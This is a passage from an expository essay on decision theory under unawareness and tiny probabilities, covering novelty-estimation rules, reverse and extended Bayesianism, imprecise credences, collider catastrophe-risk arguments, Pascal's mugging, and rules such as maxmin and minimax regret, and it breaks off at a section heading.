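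The estimate doesn't measure severity, because it only counts kinds of failure. The 12 one-offs could all be blown fuses, and the next new failure could be an explosion. The factory could average the damage from its one-offs to estimate the damage from a new kind of failure, but this works badly when most of the expected damage comes from very rare disasters. Suppose 999 failures in 1,000 cost €10,000 and the other one costs €1 billion. The true average is about €1 million per failure. But a file of 100 records has a 90% chance of containing no disaster, and its average will then be €10,000.

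### Rules for expecting novelty

An agent with few records can use a rule that starts from an assumption about how often new things appear. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2022) studies such rules for an agent that can't describe a new object before meeting it but can still form beliefs about whether the next object will be new.

The oldest rule, from the mathematician Augustus De Morgan in 1838, works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one black ball. Drawing the black ball stands for meeting something new, and the agent then puts it back along with a ball of a new colour. If the agent draws a coloured ball, meaning something it has met before, it puts the ball back with another of the same colour. After 100 draws the urn holds 101 balls, only one of them black, so the chance of something new is just under 1%. The factory would get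 this answer even if its file were full of events that had happened only once, because the rule ignores how many surprises there have been.

A later rule, by Jim Pitman and Sandy Zabell, takes past surprises into account. If the agent has met *K* kinds in *T* draws, then

chance of a new kind = (*αK* + *θ*)/(*T* + *θ*),

and the chance of a particular kind that it has met *n* times is (*n* − *α*)/(*T* + *θ*). A larger *θ* means that the agent expects more novelty at the start, and a larger *α* means that past surprises do more to raise its expectation of new ones. De Morgan's rule has *α* = 0 and *θ* = 1. If the factory has seen 30 kinds of failure in its 100 records and uses *α* = 0.4 and *θ* = 1, the chance of a new kind is 13/101, or about 13%.

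Schipper shows how to find an agent's *α* and *θ* from the bets it would accept. Suppose it has made three observations, meeting one kind once and another twice. It would pay up to 45 cents for a bet that returns €1 if the next observation is of a new kind, and up to 15 cents for a bet that returns €1 if the next observation is of the kind it has met once. If it values money in proportion to the amount, only *α* = 0.4 and *θ* = 1 fit both prices.

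So an agent can have consistent, precise credences about things it can't describe. But the prices show only what the agent believes, and it could be wrong about how often new things appear. The rules also share the main assumptions of the Good–Turing estimate, treating every draw as the result of a similar process. Schipper notes that the beliefs the rules describe concern only whether something new occurs, not its attributes.

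### When a new possibility appears

If the agent does think of a new possibility, it has to lower its credence in the old ones to give the new one any. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that it should do this without changing the odds between the old possibilities, a rule called reverse Bayesianism. It reverses what happens when an agent uses Bayes' rule to eliminate a possibility, which is that the eliminated possibility's credence is divided among the rest in proportion to the credence they already have.

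Before the first investor read the accounts, he gave 90% to a real profit and 10% to an honest loss. Suppose a colleague had raised the possibility of fraud at that point, and he had given it 5%. Under reverse Bayesianism, he should have lowered the other two probabilities to 85.5% and 9.5%, which keeps their odds at 9 to 1. The rule doesn't determine how much credence fraud should get.

Pitman and Zabell's rule for novelty satisfies reverse Bayesianism, because the odds between two known kinds depend only on how often the agent has met each. This makes sense for the factory, where discovering that rats can chew through a cable is no reason to change the odds between a leaking seal and a worn bearing.

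In other cases, keeping the old odds looks wrong. A host emails a friend a dinner invitation and gets no reply. He began with a 20% credence that she was angry with him. He thinks she would ignore the invitation 90% of the time if she were angry and 10% of the time if she weren't, so after her silence his credence in anger is 69%. Then someone points out that the invitation may have gone to her spam folder. He had never considered this, and now thinks any invitation he sends her has a 30% chance of ending up there. Under reverse Bayesianism, he should keep the odds between "angry" and "not angry" as they are. But silence was strong evidence of anger only because he had overlooked another explanation. If he redoes the calculation with the spam folder included, his credence in anger falls to 39%.

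The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, among others, have questioned reverse Bayesianism as a general rule. A defender can reply that the host applied it at the wrong time. On this view, the host should go back to his credences from before the silence, when the odds of anger were 1 to 4, keep those odds, and then update on the silence again. This gives the right answer, but the host has to remember his original credences and what he has learned since, and a limited agent often remembers its conclusion after forgetting the evidence for it.

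Schipper describes two other exceptions. First, the way an agent learns of a new possibility may itself be informative. If a car dealer mentions that a model's gearbox can fail, a buyer who had never heard of the fault may also conclude that the dealer is more honest than he had assumed. Second, some discoveries change what the old possibilities mean to the agent, as a life-changing experience can.

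In *Unforeseen Evidence*, Piermont (2021) studies cases where an agent learns of a new possibility and gets evidence about it at the same time. In his example, a patient gives probability 1/2 to disease A and 1/4 each to diseases B and C. His doctor then tells him that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that the tests rule out C2. The patient can't apply Bayes' rule directly because he never gave C2 a probability. He first divides his 1/4 for C between the two variants, say 1/8 each, then removes C2 and rescales. The result is 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1.

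Piermont calls this extended Bayesianism. The patient doesn't have to divide his credence in C equally between C1 and C2. If he puts nearly all of it on C1, the call barely changes his other credences, and if he puts nearly all of it on C2, his credence in A rises to almost 2/3. So his credence in A must end up between 1/2 and 2/3, and A must remain twice as likely as B, because the news ruled out no part of either.

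The rule is less useful when the news doesn't fit neatly within any of the possibilities the agent had considered. Suppose the doctor instead reports an unusual protein that the patient has never heard of, and that could be present or absent with any of the three diseases. Extended Bayesianism then lets the patient adopt almost any credences, as long as whatever he thought impossible stays impossible. Piermont regards this as a strength, because such evidence is a paradigm shift and the patient's earlier beliefs don't determine how to interpret it. But the rule therefore gives an agent the least guidance when the news is most surprising.

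Extended Bayesianism doesn't help the dinner host either. If he has only become aware of the spam folder and has ruled nothing out, it leaves his credence in anger at 69%.

### Expecting to discover something

An agent can expect to make discoveries without knowing what they will be. Economists call this awareness of unawareness. Schipper reports that Karni and Vierø extended their theory in 2017 to cover an agent's beliefs about becoming aware of new outcomes. He also cites Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who argue that an agent that has often met unexpected events should infer that it will meet more.

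Such an agent has an extra reason to explore. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) show this in *Unintended Consequences* with a model of an agent that is unsure what causes what and learns from the results of its actions. They begin with agents that don't expect surprises.

In one example, a colonial governor in India offers a bounty for dead cobras. He expects people to hunt the snakes and doesn't consider that they might breed them for the money. In the model, he expects to lose 2 from the snakes if he offers no bounty and 1 from paying the bounty if he does. People breed cobras, many escape, and he loses 5. Because he can't explain this result with his beliefs, he revises them and withdraws the bounty.

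In another example, a tribe performs a ritual every morning because it believes that the sun won't rise otherwise. The sun rises every day, as the tribe predicts, so the tribe never learns that it is wrong. The governor discovers his mistake only because the act that looked best to him happened to expose it. Neither he nor the tribe sees any value in experimenting, because both are certain of their beliefs.

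Halpern and colleagues then let the agent suspect that its beliefs are incomplete. It gives each act *a* a chance *ξ*(*a*) of producing something it can't explain, and gives such a discovery a value *v*\*. The value of an act becomes

*ξ*(*a*)*v*\* + [1 − *ξ*(*a*)] × (its value if nothing inexplicable happens).

Suppose a familiar act is worth 10 and can't surprise the agent. An untried act is worth 8 if nothing inexplicable happens, but has a 5% chance of leading to a discovery worth *v*\*. Its expected value is 0.05*v*\* + 7.6, so the agent should try it if a discovery is worth more than 48. An agent that expected no surprises would never try it. If the familiar act were worth 50, a discovery would have to be worth more than 848. The paper points out that exploring for its own sake therefore appeals mainly to agents whose known options are poor.

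The agent also revises its estimate of the chance of surprise as it learns. An agent with good records could start from something like the Good–Turing estimate, using the share of its past experiments that turned up something new. It has less evidence for estimating *v*\*, because it has to value a discovery without knowing what the discovery is.

The model also gives every discovery the same value. This is reasonable for a scientist choosing among safe experiments, but less so for the investor, who could discover the fraud by paying an auditor or by losing his money. Both would teach him the same thing, but the audit costs far less. An agent guarding against catastrophes would need a separate value for each way of finding out, and some of those values would be large and negative.

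### The case against a single number

An agent can also decline to give unforeseen possibilities a precise probability. It can have imprecise credences, representing its beliefs by a set of probabilities without picking one. For example, the investor who found the empty warehouses might say only that the chance of "something else" is between 5% and 84%. If the same act is best throughout that range, she doesn't need to be more precise.

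DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that some decisions leave a range too wide to give any guidance. He considers people who want to do the most good for everyone, counting every consequence of their actions into the far future. They have to compare strategies across outcomes they can describe only vaguely and outcomes they haven't thought of.

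His method is to describe several more specific versions of each vague outcome, give each version a value, and use every reasonable probability distribution over them. Each strategy then has a set of expected values. One strategy is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every distribution in the set. If some distributions favour each strategy, he thinks the agent should suspend judgment between them. (Other rules for choosing with a set of probabilities, such as maxmin expected utility, do give an answer in such cases.)

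DiGiovanni applies this to work on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. With one set of guesses, the work improves the future by 0.0058 units of value. If he changes only the guess for the value of a future shaped by benevolent humans, from 2.0 to 0.2, the same work makes the future worse by 0.0122 units. He considers both guesses reasonable, so he thinks it would be arbitrary to average them or choose between them.

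He also doubts that an agent can learn about missing possibilities from the ones it has found. People notice what interests them and what their friends discuss, so the possibilities they have thought of are a biased sample, and they don't know the direction of the bias. The factory would have the same problem if it lost the records of its worst failures.

One reply is that the same argument would require people to suspend judgment about lunch, which would be silly, because somebody who eats a sandwich can't rule out harms that nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni answers that people understand how sandwiches affect them and have a long record of eating them safely. His critics respond that understanding one mechanism doesn't rule out unknown ones, and that no past case is exactly like the next. In their view, the far future differs from lunch or an election only in being harder to predict.

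They are probably right that the difference is one of degree, but it is a very large difference. Billions of sandwiches provide the kind of record that the Good–Turing estimate needs, but nobody has records of even a hundred strategies and their effects over thousands of years.

Another reply is that people have to act anyway. The essay *a case for ignoring unawareness 1* argues that an impartial agent's way of making decisions may be incomplete even without unawareness, for instance because the agent has no basis for picking a prior, but that the agent might still be able to choose. Some critics think that unforeseen good and bad effects cancel out on average, so an agent can base its decisions on the effects it does foresee.

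Suppose strategy A's foreseeable consequences are better than strategy B's by 1, but unforeseen consequences could favour either by as much as 1,000. An agent that assumes the unforeseen part cancels out expects A to be better by 1, and chooses it. DiGiovanni's agent has some probabilities in its set that favour B, so it has no verdict, and it would still have none if A's foreseeable advantage were 2 instead of 1.

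Not knowing which way unforeseen effects go isn't enough reason to assume they cancel out. We expect heads half the time because a coin is symmetric, but a biased sample of possibilities gives us no similar reason to expect the missing ones to balance. DiGiovanni is therefore right that the calculation shows less than it seems to. Under his rule, the total consequences give no reason to prefer A, but an agent that has to choose can still take A for the foreseeable gain. Even an agent that trusts the calculation should give A only slightly more than a 50% chance of turning out better.

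## Can a very small probability of catastrophe be believed?

An agent can overlook a flaw in its own reasoning as easily as it can overlook a possibility. This matters most when the reasoning leads to a very small probability. Suppose scientists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that a planned experiment will cause a global catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that nobody should simply adopt this figure, because it is the probability of catastrophe assuming that the scientists' argument is sound.

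### The chance that the argument is wrong

Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. Then

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) *P*(not *A*).

The scientists have estimated only *P*(*X* | *A*). In Ord and colleagues' example, the argument looks very solid, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw. If it is flawed, the chance of a catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The first term is just under one in a billion and the second is one in a million, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the scientists' figure. If the catastrophe did happen, there would be a 99.9% chance that the argument had been flawed.

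The same applies if the scientists call the catastrophe impossible. The first term is then zero, but the second is still one in a million.

The correction hardly matters for ordinary probabilities. If the scientists had calculated a 10% chance, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw could only move the total to somewhere between 9.99% and 10.09%. Even for tiny probabilities, the correction matters only when the stakes are high. An extra one-in-a-million chance is worth investigating if the outcome is a billion deaths, but not if it is a house fire.

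### How arguments fail

To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. Someone working out whether an asteroid will hit Earth takes a theory of gravity, uses it to build a model of the asteroid's path, and then does the calculations. The theory and the model don't have to be exactly true, only accurate enough for the question. Newton's theory is accurate enough for most asteroids, but a model that leaves out the pull of the other planets may not be.

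The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 is their example of a bad model. The designers at Los Alamos were experts in a hard science and knew that the stakes were high, but they expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the relevant nuclear physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

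Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was wrong because the theory behind it was incomplete. He calculated from the planet's heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which keeps it warm. A physicist who forgot radioactivity today would be making a modelling mistake, but Kelvin could not have put it on a list of things to check because he had not conceived of it.

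Calculations also fail because of simple mistakes. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program produced figures in imperial units and another treated them as metric. A bug in a standard search routine in the Java programming language went unnoticed for nine years because it caused errors only with very long lists.

An argument is sound only if all three parts hold. If each part has a 1% chance of failing when the parts before it hold, the whole argument has about a 3% chance of failing.

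Nobody has good statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues use error rates from other fields, all from 2008 or earlier. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Another found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in samples from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong 1 to 2% of the time. Risk analysts have more time to check their work than nurses do, but Ord and colleagues doubt that analysts are many orders of magnitude more reliable. They think a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake per simple calculation is a reasonable estimate.

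These rates measure different things. Most of the errors in the two journals came from rounding or copying, and many such errors would not change a paper's conclusion. If "flaw" means any mistake, flaws are common but hardly make a catastrophe more likely. Mistakes that destroy the case for safety are rarer and more dangerous. An agent can use either definition of "flaw", but it has to use the same one in both factors of the second term. Multiplying the 11% rate for all mistakes by the probability of catastrophe given a mistake that destroys the case for safety would greatly exaggerate the risk.

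### The Brookhaven collider

In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, some people worried that it might destroy the Earth. They feared that a collision between gold nuclei would produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter containing a third type of quark besides the two in ordinary nuclei. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract nuclei, absorb them and grow until it had consumed the planet.

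Brookhaven's safety review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Busza and colleagues, argued on theoretical grounds that strangelets small enough for a collider to produce would be too unstable to be dangerous, and that collisions of heavy nuclei are a poor way to make them. Physicists also wanted evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions for billions of years, apparently without harm.

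The Moon has survived cosmic rays without an atmosphere to protect it, but Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noticed that this does not rule out danger from a collider. A cosmic ray hits the Moon at nearly the speed of light, so a strangelet produced there would also be moving fast and would probably break up. In the collider, two beams meet head on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest.

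Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head on with each other in space. A slow strangelet from such a collision would come to rest in the surrounding gas. Some of that gas would later collapse into a star, and the strangelet would convert the star to strange matter in an explosion like a supernova. Astronomers would have noticed if such explosions had increased the number of supernovae by half. From this, they calculated that a single collision has less than a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of producing a dangerous strangelet. With 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the risk is below 2 in a billion a year.

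Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in this argument. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%. The figure of 2 in a billion is then close to the total risk only if the chance of a catastrophe, given a mistake, is well below one in 1.5 million. One step is the assumption that strangelets survive collisions at up to a tenth of the speed of light. The limit on the risk varies with the inverse cube of that speed, so if the true speed is a twentieth of the speed of light, the limit is eight times higher.

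In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), the physicist Adrian Kent points out that a strangelet might last longer than a microsecond but less than a million years. If made in a laboratory, it could then destroy the Earth, but almost all strangelets formed in space would decay before they reached a star, so the supernova rate would not be evidence of safety. The Moon's survival gives no useful limit either if only collisions between nuclei as heavy as gold make strangelets, because the Moon's surface contains plenty of iron but very little gold. Kent did not think either possibility was likely, but he argued that anyone who claims a risk below 2 in a billion must be at least that sure of every assumption behind the claim. Even an objection with a 1% chance of being right therefore matters, although scientists sensibly ignore such ideas in everyday research.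 He recommends giving one team the job of arguing that an experiment is safe and another the job of finding flaws in the case.

His later paper, Kent (2003), *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, explains that these figures are upper limits, not estimates. The true risk is zero if current theory is right. But the limit alone is no more reassuring than a risk of exactly that size would be. Over the collider's planned ten years, the limit is 2 in 100 million, which allows for up to 120 expected deaths in a population of 6 billion. Kent doubts that any government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

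Dar and colleagues said it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years, but this misreads their own limit on the risk. If the risk were at that limit, 2 in a billion a year, the expected number of catastrophes in that time would be one, and the chance of at least one would be about 63%.

The Brookhaven reviewers made a similar mistake. The first version of their review described limits as weak as 1 in 10,000 for the whole ten years as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent suggests they may have been misled by how strongly the Moon's survival counts against a near-certain disaster. On the reviewers' most cautious assumptions, if the collider were almost certain to make a killer strangelet, cosmic rays should already have made about 10,000 on the Moon, and it would almost certainly have been destroyed. But if the collider had a 1-in-10,000 chance of making one, cosmic rays should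 have made about one on the Moon, which would have had a 37% chance of escaping. Its survival is therefore very weak evidence against a risk of that size. After Kent's criticism, the reviewers withdrew the reassurance, improved their limits about tenfold, and rested their case on the theoretical arguments.

To judge how small a risk would be acceptable, Kent compares the collider with British rules for nuclear waste, which, in his summary, did not permit a risk above one in a million a year of killing about five people. The same standard would limit the risk of killing the whole population to about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, and counting future generations would make the limit far stricter. Some people at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, discussed a looser "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid,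 perhaps one in a billion a year. Kent objects that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not defend itself by saying that many more people die of natural causes.

### A flaw that went unnoticed for five years

The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out another gap. Physicists had treated the Earth's long survival as evidence that such catastrophes are rare. But nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet. Even if catastrophes destroyed nearly every planet, all the observers would be on the lucky ones. (The supernova argument is less exposed to this problem, since people can watch distant stars explode.)

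Tegmark and Bostrom then tried to close the gap using the Earth's age. If catastrophes were common, few places would stay intact long enough for a planet to form as late as the Earth did. They derived an upper limit of one natural catastrophe per billion years, with 99.9% confidence, and then put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

This correction may be flawed too. *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* replies that many kinds of catastrophe would not stop planets from forming. For example, hostile robots that colonise space would presumably take existing planets rather than wait for new ones, so the Earth's late formation would be poor evidence that it is safe from them. The paper also rejects the inference from natural catastrophes to collider risks.

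The story shows that experts can rely on a faulty safety argument for years, and that a later, much smaller estimate of the risk need not be more trustworthy. This doesn't imply that the collider was dangerous.

### Layers of argument at CERN

The next dispute was about CERN's Large Hadron Collider and black holes. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts how the case for safety changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future would have enough energy to make a black hole. Two years later, other physicists showed that CERN's new collider might, if space has extra dimensions. CERN replied in a 2003 report that any such black holes would evaporate at once by Hawking radiation, a process that physicists widely accept but have never observed in a black hole. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned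 it.

CERN then commissioned more work, which resulted in Giddings and Mangano (2008), *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. The paper gives several arguments, and each later one assumes that the earlier ones have failed.

The argument starts from the claim that black holes should evaporate. Hawking's calculation predicts this. Independently, quantum theory implies that a heavy object will decay into lighter ones unless a conservation law prevents it, and no known law would prevent these black holes from decaying.

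Even if the black holes were stable, most would begin with an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made the same kind of black holes in the atmosphere, and the charged ones would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, which have both survived. The black holes would therefore be dangerous only if they lost their charge without evaporating, even though similar quantum effects cause both processes.

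If this happens too, how fast a neutral black hole grows depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its form in extra dimensions to its familiar form. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, the black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the Earth would otherwise last. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays should have destroyed white dwarfs, the dense remains of burnt-out stars, but astronomers can see white dwarfs more than a billion years old. Both arguments apply between about 1.5 and 20 nanometres. Neutron stars, which are even denser, provide a further check.

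Ord and colleagues consider three separate layers of argument much better than a single long chain. One mistake can ruin the conclusion of a 30-step chain, whereas all three layers would have to fail. If each has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. The layers also have different weaknesses. The argument about charge relies on the survival of the Earth and the Sun, so it has the gap that Tegmark and Bostrom found, but the argument about white dwarfs doesn't.

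But they are not fully independent. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a shared misunderstanding of gravity would make all three fail, the combined chance of failure is about one in a thousand, however good the layers are otherwise. The people checking an argument can also share blind spots. Johnson reports that all five members of the group that assessed the collider's safety worked in CERN's own theory division, and that one of its leading physicists called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion". He also recalls that one of the collider's magnets broke apart during a test in 2007 because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, a mistake that four engineering reviews had also missed. If the reviews had been independent and each had a 90% chance of catching the mistake, all four would have missed it only once in 10,000 times.

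Giddings and Mangano conclude that there is "no risk of any significance whatsoever", without giving a probability. This avoids false precision, but it leaves outsiders no figure to compare with a standard of acceptable risk. According to Johnson, CERN told its officials to say that the probability was zero rather than very small.

Ord and colleagues were not satisfied even with the layered argument. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety case has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good argument for so low a figure. Part of such an argument is that even if every layer fails, the collider can't make black holes unless space has extra dimensions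 of the right kind, which most physicists think unlikely. An agent that gave this a 1% chance could put the chance of disaster given a flaw at no more than 1%. Lowering that to 0.15% would take one or two more considerations of this sort.

### How far to trust the correction

The chance of disaster given a flawed argument is the hardest number to estimate. It resembles the probability of the evidence under a catch-all hypothesis, because the agent has to judge what would follow from a mistake that it can't describe. The result depends heavily on it. With a reported risk of one in a billion and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, the totals are:

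| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

The formula shows that the agent has to judge how worried it would be about the experiment without the scientists' argument. It doesn't supply a precise number to replace the reported one. The agent can accept the reported figure if it would have thought the disaster absurd anyway, but not if it relied on the argument to dismiss a real worry.

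The correction raises the risk, even though a mistake could also have made the scientists' figure too high. Ord and colleagues agree that for most estimates the error could go either way, but a figure of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion and can rise by almost 1. For the same reason, doubt about an argument usually lowers a probability very close to 1.

Some tiny probabilities are sound. In a lottery where players pick six numbers out of 49, a ticket has about a one in 14 million chance of winning. The organisers' argument for this figure could be flawed, for instance because some of the balls are heavier than others. But if the player doesn't know which balls are heavier, any one ticket is as likely to gain from the flaw as another, and the chances of all the possible tickets must still sum to 1. The player's probability of winning given a flaw is therefore still about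 one in 14 million, and the formula leaves the total unchanged. This reasoning doesn't apply to the collider, because it has no such symmetry.

The argument also applies to itself, since Ord and colleagues may be wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take reported risks at face value. The probability in their example is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in 10 million. That is a tenth of their figure but 100 times the scientists' figure.

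An agent can support a very small probability with a second argument that uses different theories and data, which reduces the chance that every argument is flawed. Checking the calculations independently also helps, and so does asking what else would have to be true for the disaster to happen. These steps don't remove the doubt completely, but the doubt only has to become small compared with the stakes.

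### Pascal's mugging

Álvaro de Rújula, who led CERN's panel on the strangelet risk, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit on the risk by the world's population. Kent replies that ordinary risk analysis routinely does this, and that a 2-in-100-million chance of killing 6 billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. But multiplying does lead to absurd results in some cases.

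A stranger tells a passer-by that unless he gives her €10, she will use secret powers to kill a trillion people. He thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that this is true. The expected loss from refusing is then 1,000 lives, so he should apparently pay. If he lowers his credence to one in a trillion, she can threaten a thousand times as many people. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging. An agent that takes every such story seriously will keep responding to whichever one involves the largest number of victims.

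Doubts about tiny probabilities make the problem worse. The passer-by would like to say that the chance is 1 in 10³⁰, but any argument he has for that figure is far more likely than that to be wrong.

Ord and colleagues discuss a related worry, that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks balance. This is reasonable for the pencil, but it works less well against the stranger, because she has said which choice will lead to the deaths. Her word is very poor evidence, but with a trillion lives at stake, even a minute difference between the two risks outweighs €10.

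Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, proposes some conditions for taking such a calculation seriously. The agent must be confident of a lower limit on the probability and an upper limit on the impact, and must survey other hypotheses whose probability times impact is as large or larger. The passer-by can't meet any of these conditions. He has no evidence for a lower limit on the probability, and the stranger can threaten any number of people. He also can't survey all the rival hypotheses, because there is no end to them. In one, somebody else threatens ten trillion people tomorrow and wants the same €10. He can keep his money, at least until he has compared the threat with better-supported ways of saving lives.

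These conditions are in tension with Kent's own case against the Brookhaven collider. Nobody had established a lower limit above zero on the chance of a killer strangelet, yet in 2003 he asked people to treat the *upper* limit as if it were the true risk. The two positions are compatible if the burden of proof depends on what someone is asking for. Physicists who want to expose everybody to a possible danger should show that the risk is small enough, while someone who wants other people's money or attention for a remote danger should show that it is large enough. This division seems sensible, but it rests on a judgement about responsibility that expected utility alone doesn't supply.

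Kent now has the second burden himself, because he wants more research into physics beyond quantum theory. He gives 1% credence to the possibility that measurements quantum theory does not allow will make computers much more powerful in the medium term. He thinks it would be much better for humans to make such a discovery while they can still steer the development of AI. He says that even credences a thousand times smaller would justify the research, unless Pascal's mugging is a reason to scale down the impact very substantially. He doesn't settle whether it is, and he presents the survey of rival hypotheses as work still to be done. An agent with limited time can't finish such a survey, because the list of remote possibilities has no end, but it can compare the few for which someone has described a mechanism and found evidence.

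## How should an agent choose when it does not trust its probabilities?

An agent that doubts its figures can often give only a range for a probability. The strangelet argument, for example, allowed a risk from zero to 2 in a billion a year. Calculating expected utility requires a single probability, so the agent has to pick a number from the range or use a different decision rule.

### Four rules and one coin

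Suppose a coin may be bent, and all an agent knows is that its chance of landing heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. Somebody offers a bet that wins 1.10 on heads and loses 1 on tails, measured in units of utility. If the chance of heads is *p*, the bet has an expected utility of

1.10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2.1*p* − 1.

The expected value is −0.16 if *p* is 0.4, 0.05 if it is 0.5 and 0.26 if it is 0.6. A mirror bet, which wins 1.10 on tails and loses 1 on heads, has the same three values in reverse order.

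An agent that sees no reason to favour either side can assign each a probability of 0.5 and maximise expected utility. It then accepts either bet, because it expects to gain 0.05.

Maxmin expected utility is more cautious. The agent finds each act's lowest expected utility across the probabilities it considers admissible, then chooses the act with the highest minimum. The heads bet scores −0.16 and refusing it scores 0, so the agent refuses. It refuses the tails bet for the same reason. But it accepts the two bets together, because one wins 1.10 and the other loses 1, for a sure gain of 0.10. No single probability of heads justifies both refusals, since refusing the heads bet makes sense only if that probability is below about 0.476, and refusing the tails bet only if it is above about 0.524.

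Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 for agents with no probabilities, but it also works for agents with a range of probabilities. An act's regret is how far its expected utility falls below that of the best available act, and the agent picks the act whose largest possible regret is smallest. The largest regret from accepting the heads bet is 0.16, when the chance of heads is 0.4. The largest regret from refusing it is 0.26, when the chance is 0.6, so the agent accepts.

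In *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002, first circulated in 1986), the economist Truman Bewley proposes keeping the status quo unless every admissible probability favours a change. Under this rule, an agent that starts with no bet refuses each bet separately but accepts both together.

| Rule | Heads bet alone | Tails bet alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility at 0.5 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
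| Maxmin expected utility | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| Minimax regret | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Bewley's rule | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |

With only two options and a range like this one, minimax regret always agrees with expected utility at the midpoint. A third option can make them disagree. Suppose the agent may take either bet but not both. The heads bet now has a regret of up to 0.42, because if the chance of heads is 0.4, the agent gets −0.16 when the tails bet would have been worth 0.26. The tails bet has the same maximum regret. Refusing both has a regret of at most 0.26, so the agent refuses both. It would have accepted the heads bet if the tails bet had not been available, even though it doesn't choose the tails bet either.

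### Ellsberg's choices

The best-known case for treating unknown probabilities differently from known ones comes from Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather win $100 if a ball drawn at random is red than if it is black. But they would also rather win $100 if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow.

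The first preference suggests that black is less likely than red. The second suggests the opposite, since yellow wins under both options and so can't affect the choice. Maxmin expected utility explains both preferences. The chance of red is exactly 1/3, while the chance of black could be as low as 0. The chance of black or yellow is exactly 2/3, while the chance of red or yellow could be as low as 1/3.

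Ellsberg put his problems to leading decision theorists and gave them time to reconsider. Paul Samuelson kept to Savage's axioms, but Savage himself broke them and stood by his choices after thinking it over. This is awkward for the theory because Savage had offered his axioms as rules that a reasonable person would want to follow on reflection.

Ellsberg thought that people act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, rather than assuming it will happen. His rule takes a weighted average of an act's expected utility at the best estimate and its lowest expected utility. The weight on the best estimate measures the agent's confidence in it. For the heads bet, the two values are 0.05 and −0.16, so an agent accepts the bet if this weight is above about 76%. Ellsberg also considered the minority who preferred the unknown proportions just as reasonable as the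 majority, though this formula cannot explain their preference.

Howard Raiffa replied with an argument that uses a fair coin. Under plan A, heads gives a person the bet on red and tails gives the bet on black or yellow. Under plan B, heads gives the bet on black and tails gives the bet on red or yellow. Anybody with the usual preferences likes plan A's bet better whichever way the coin lands, so apparently they should prefer plan A. But the plans are equivalent, because whatever colour the ball is, each plan wins on one side of the coin and loses on the other, which gives it a 50% chance of winning.

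### The axioms behind maxmin

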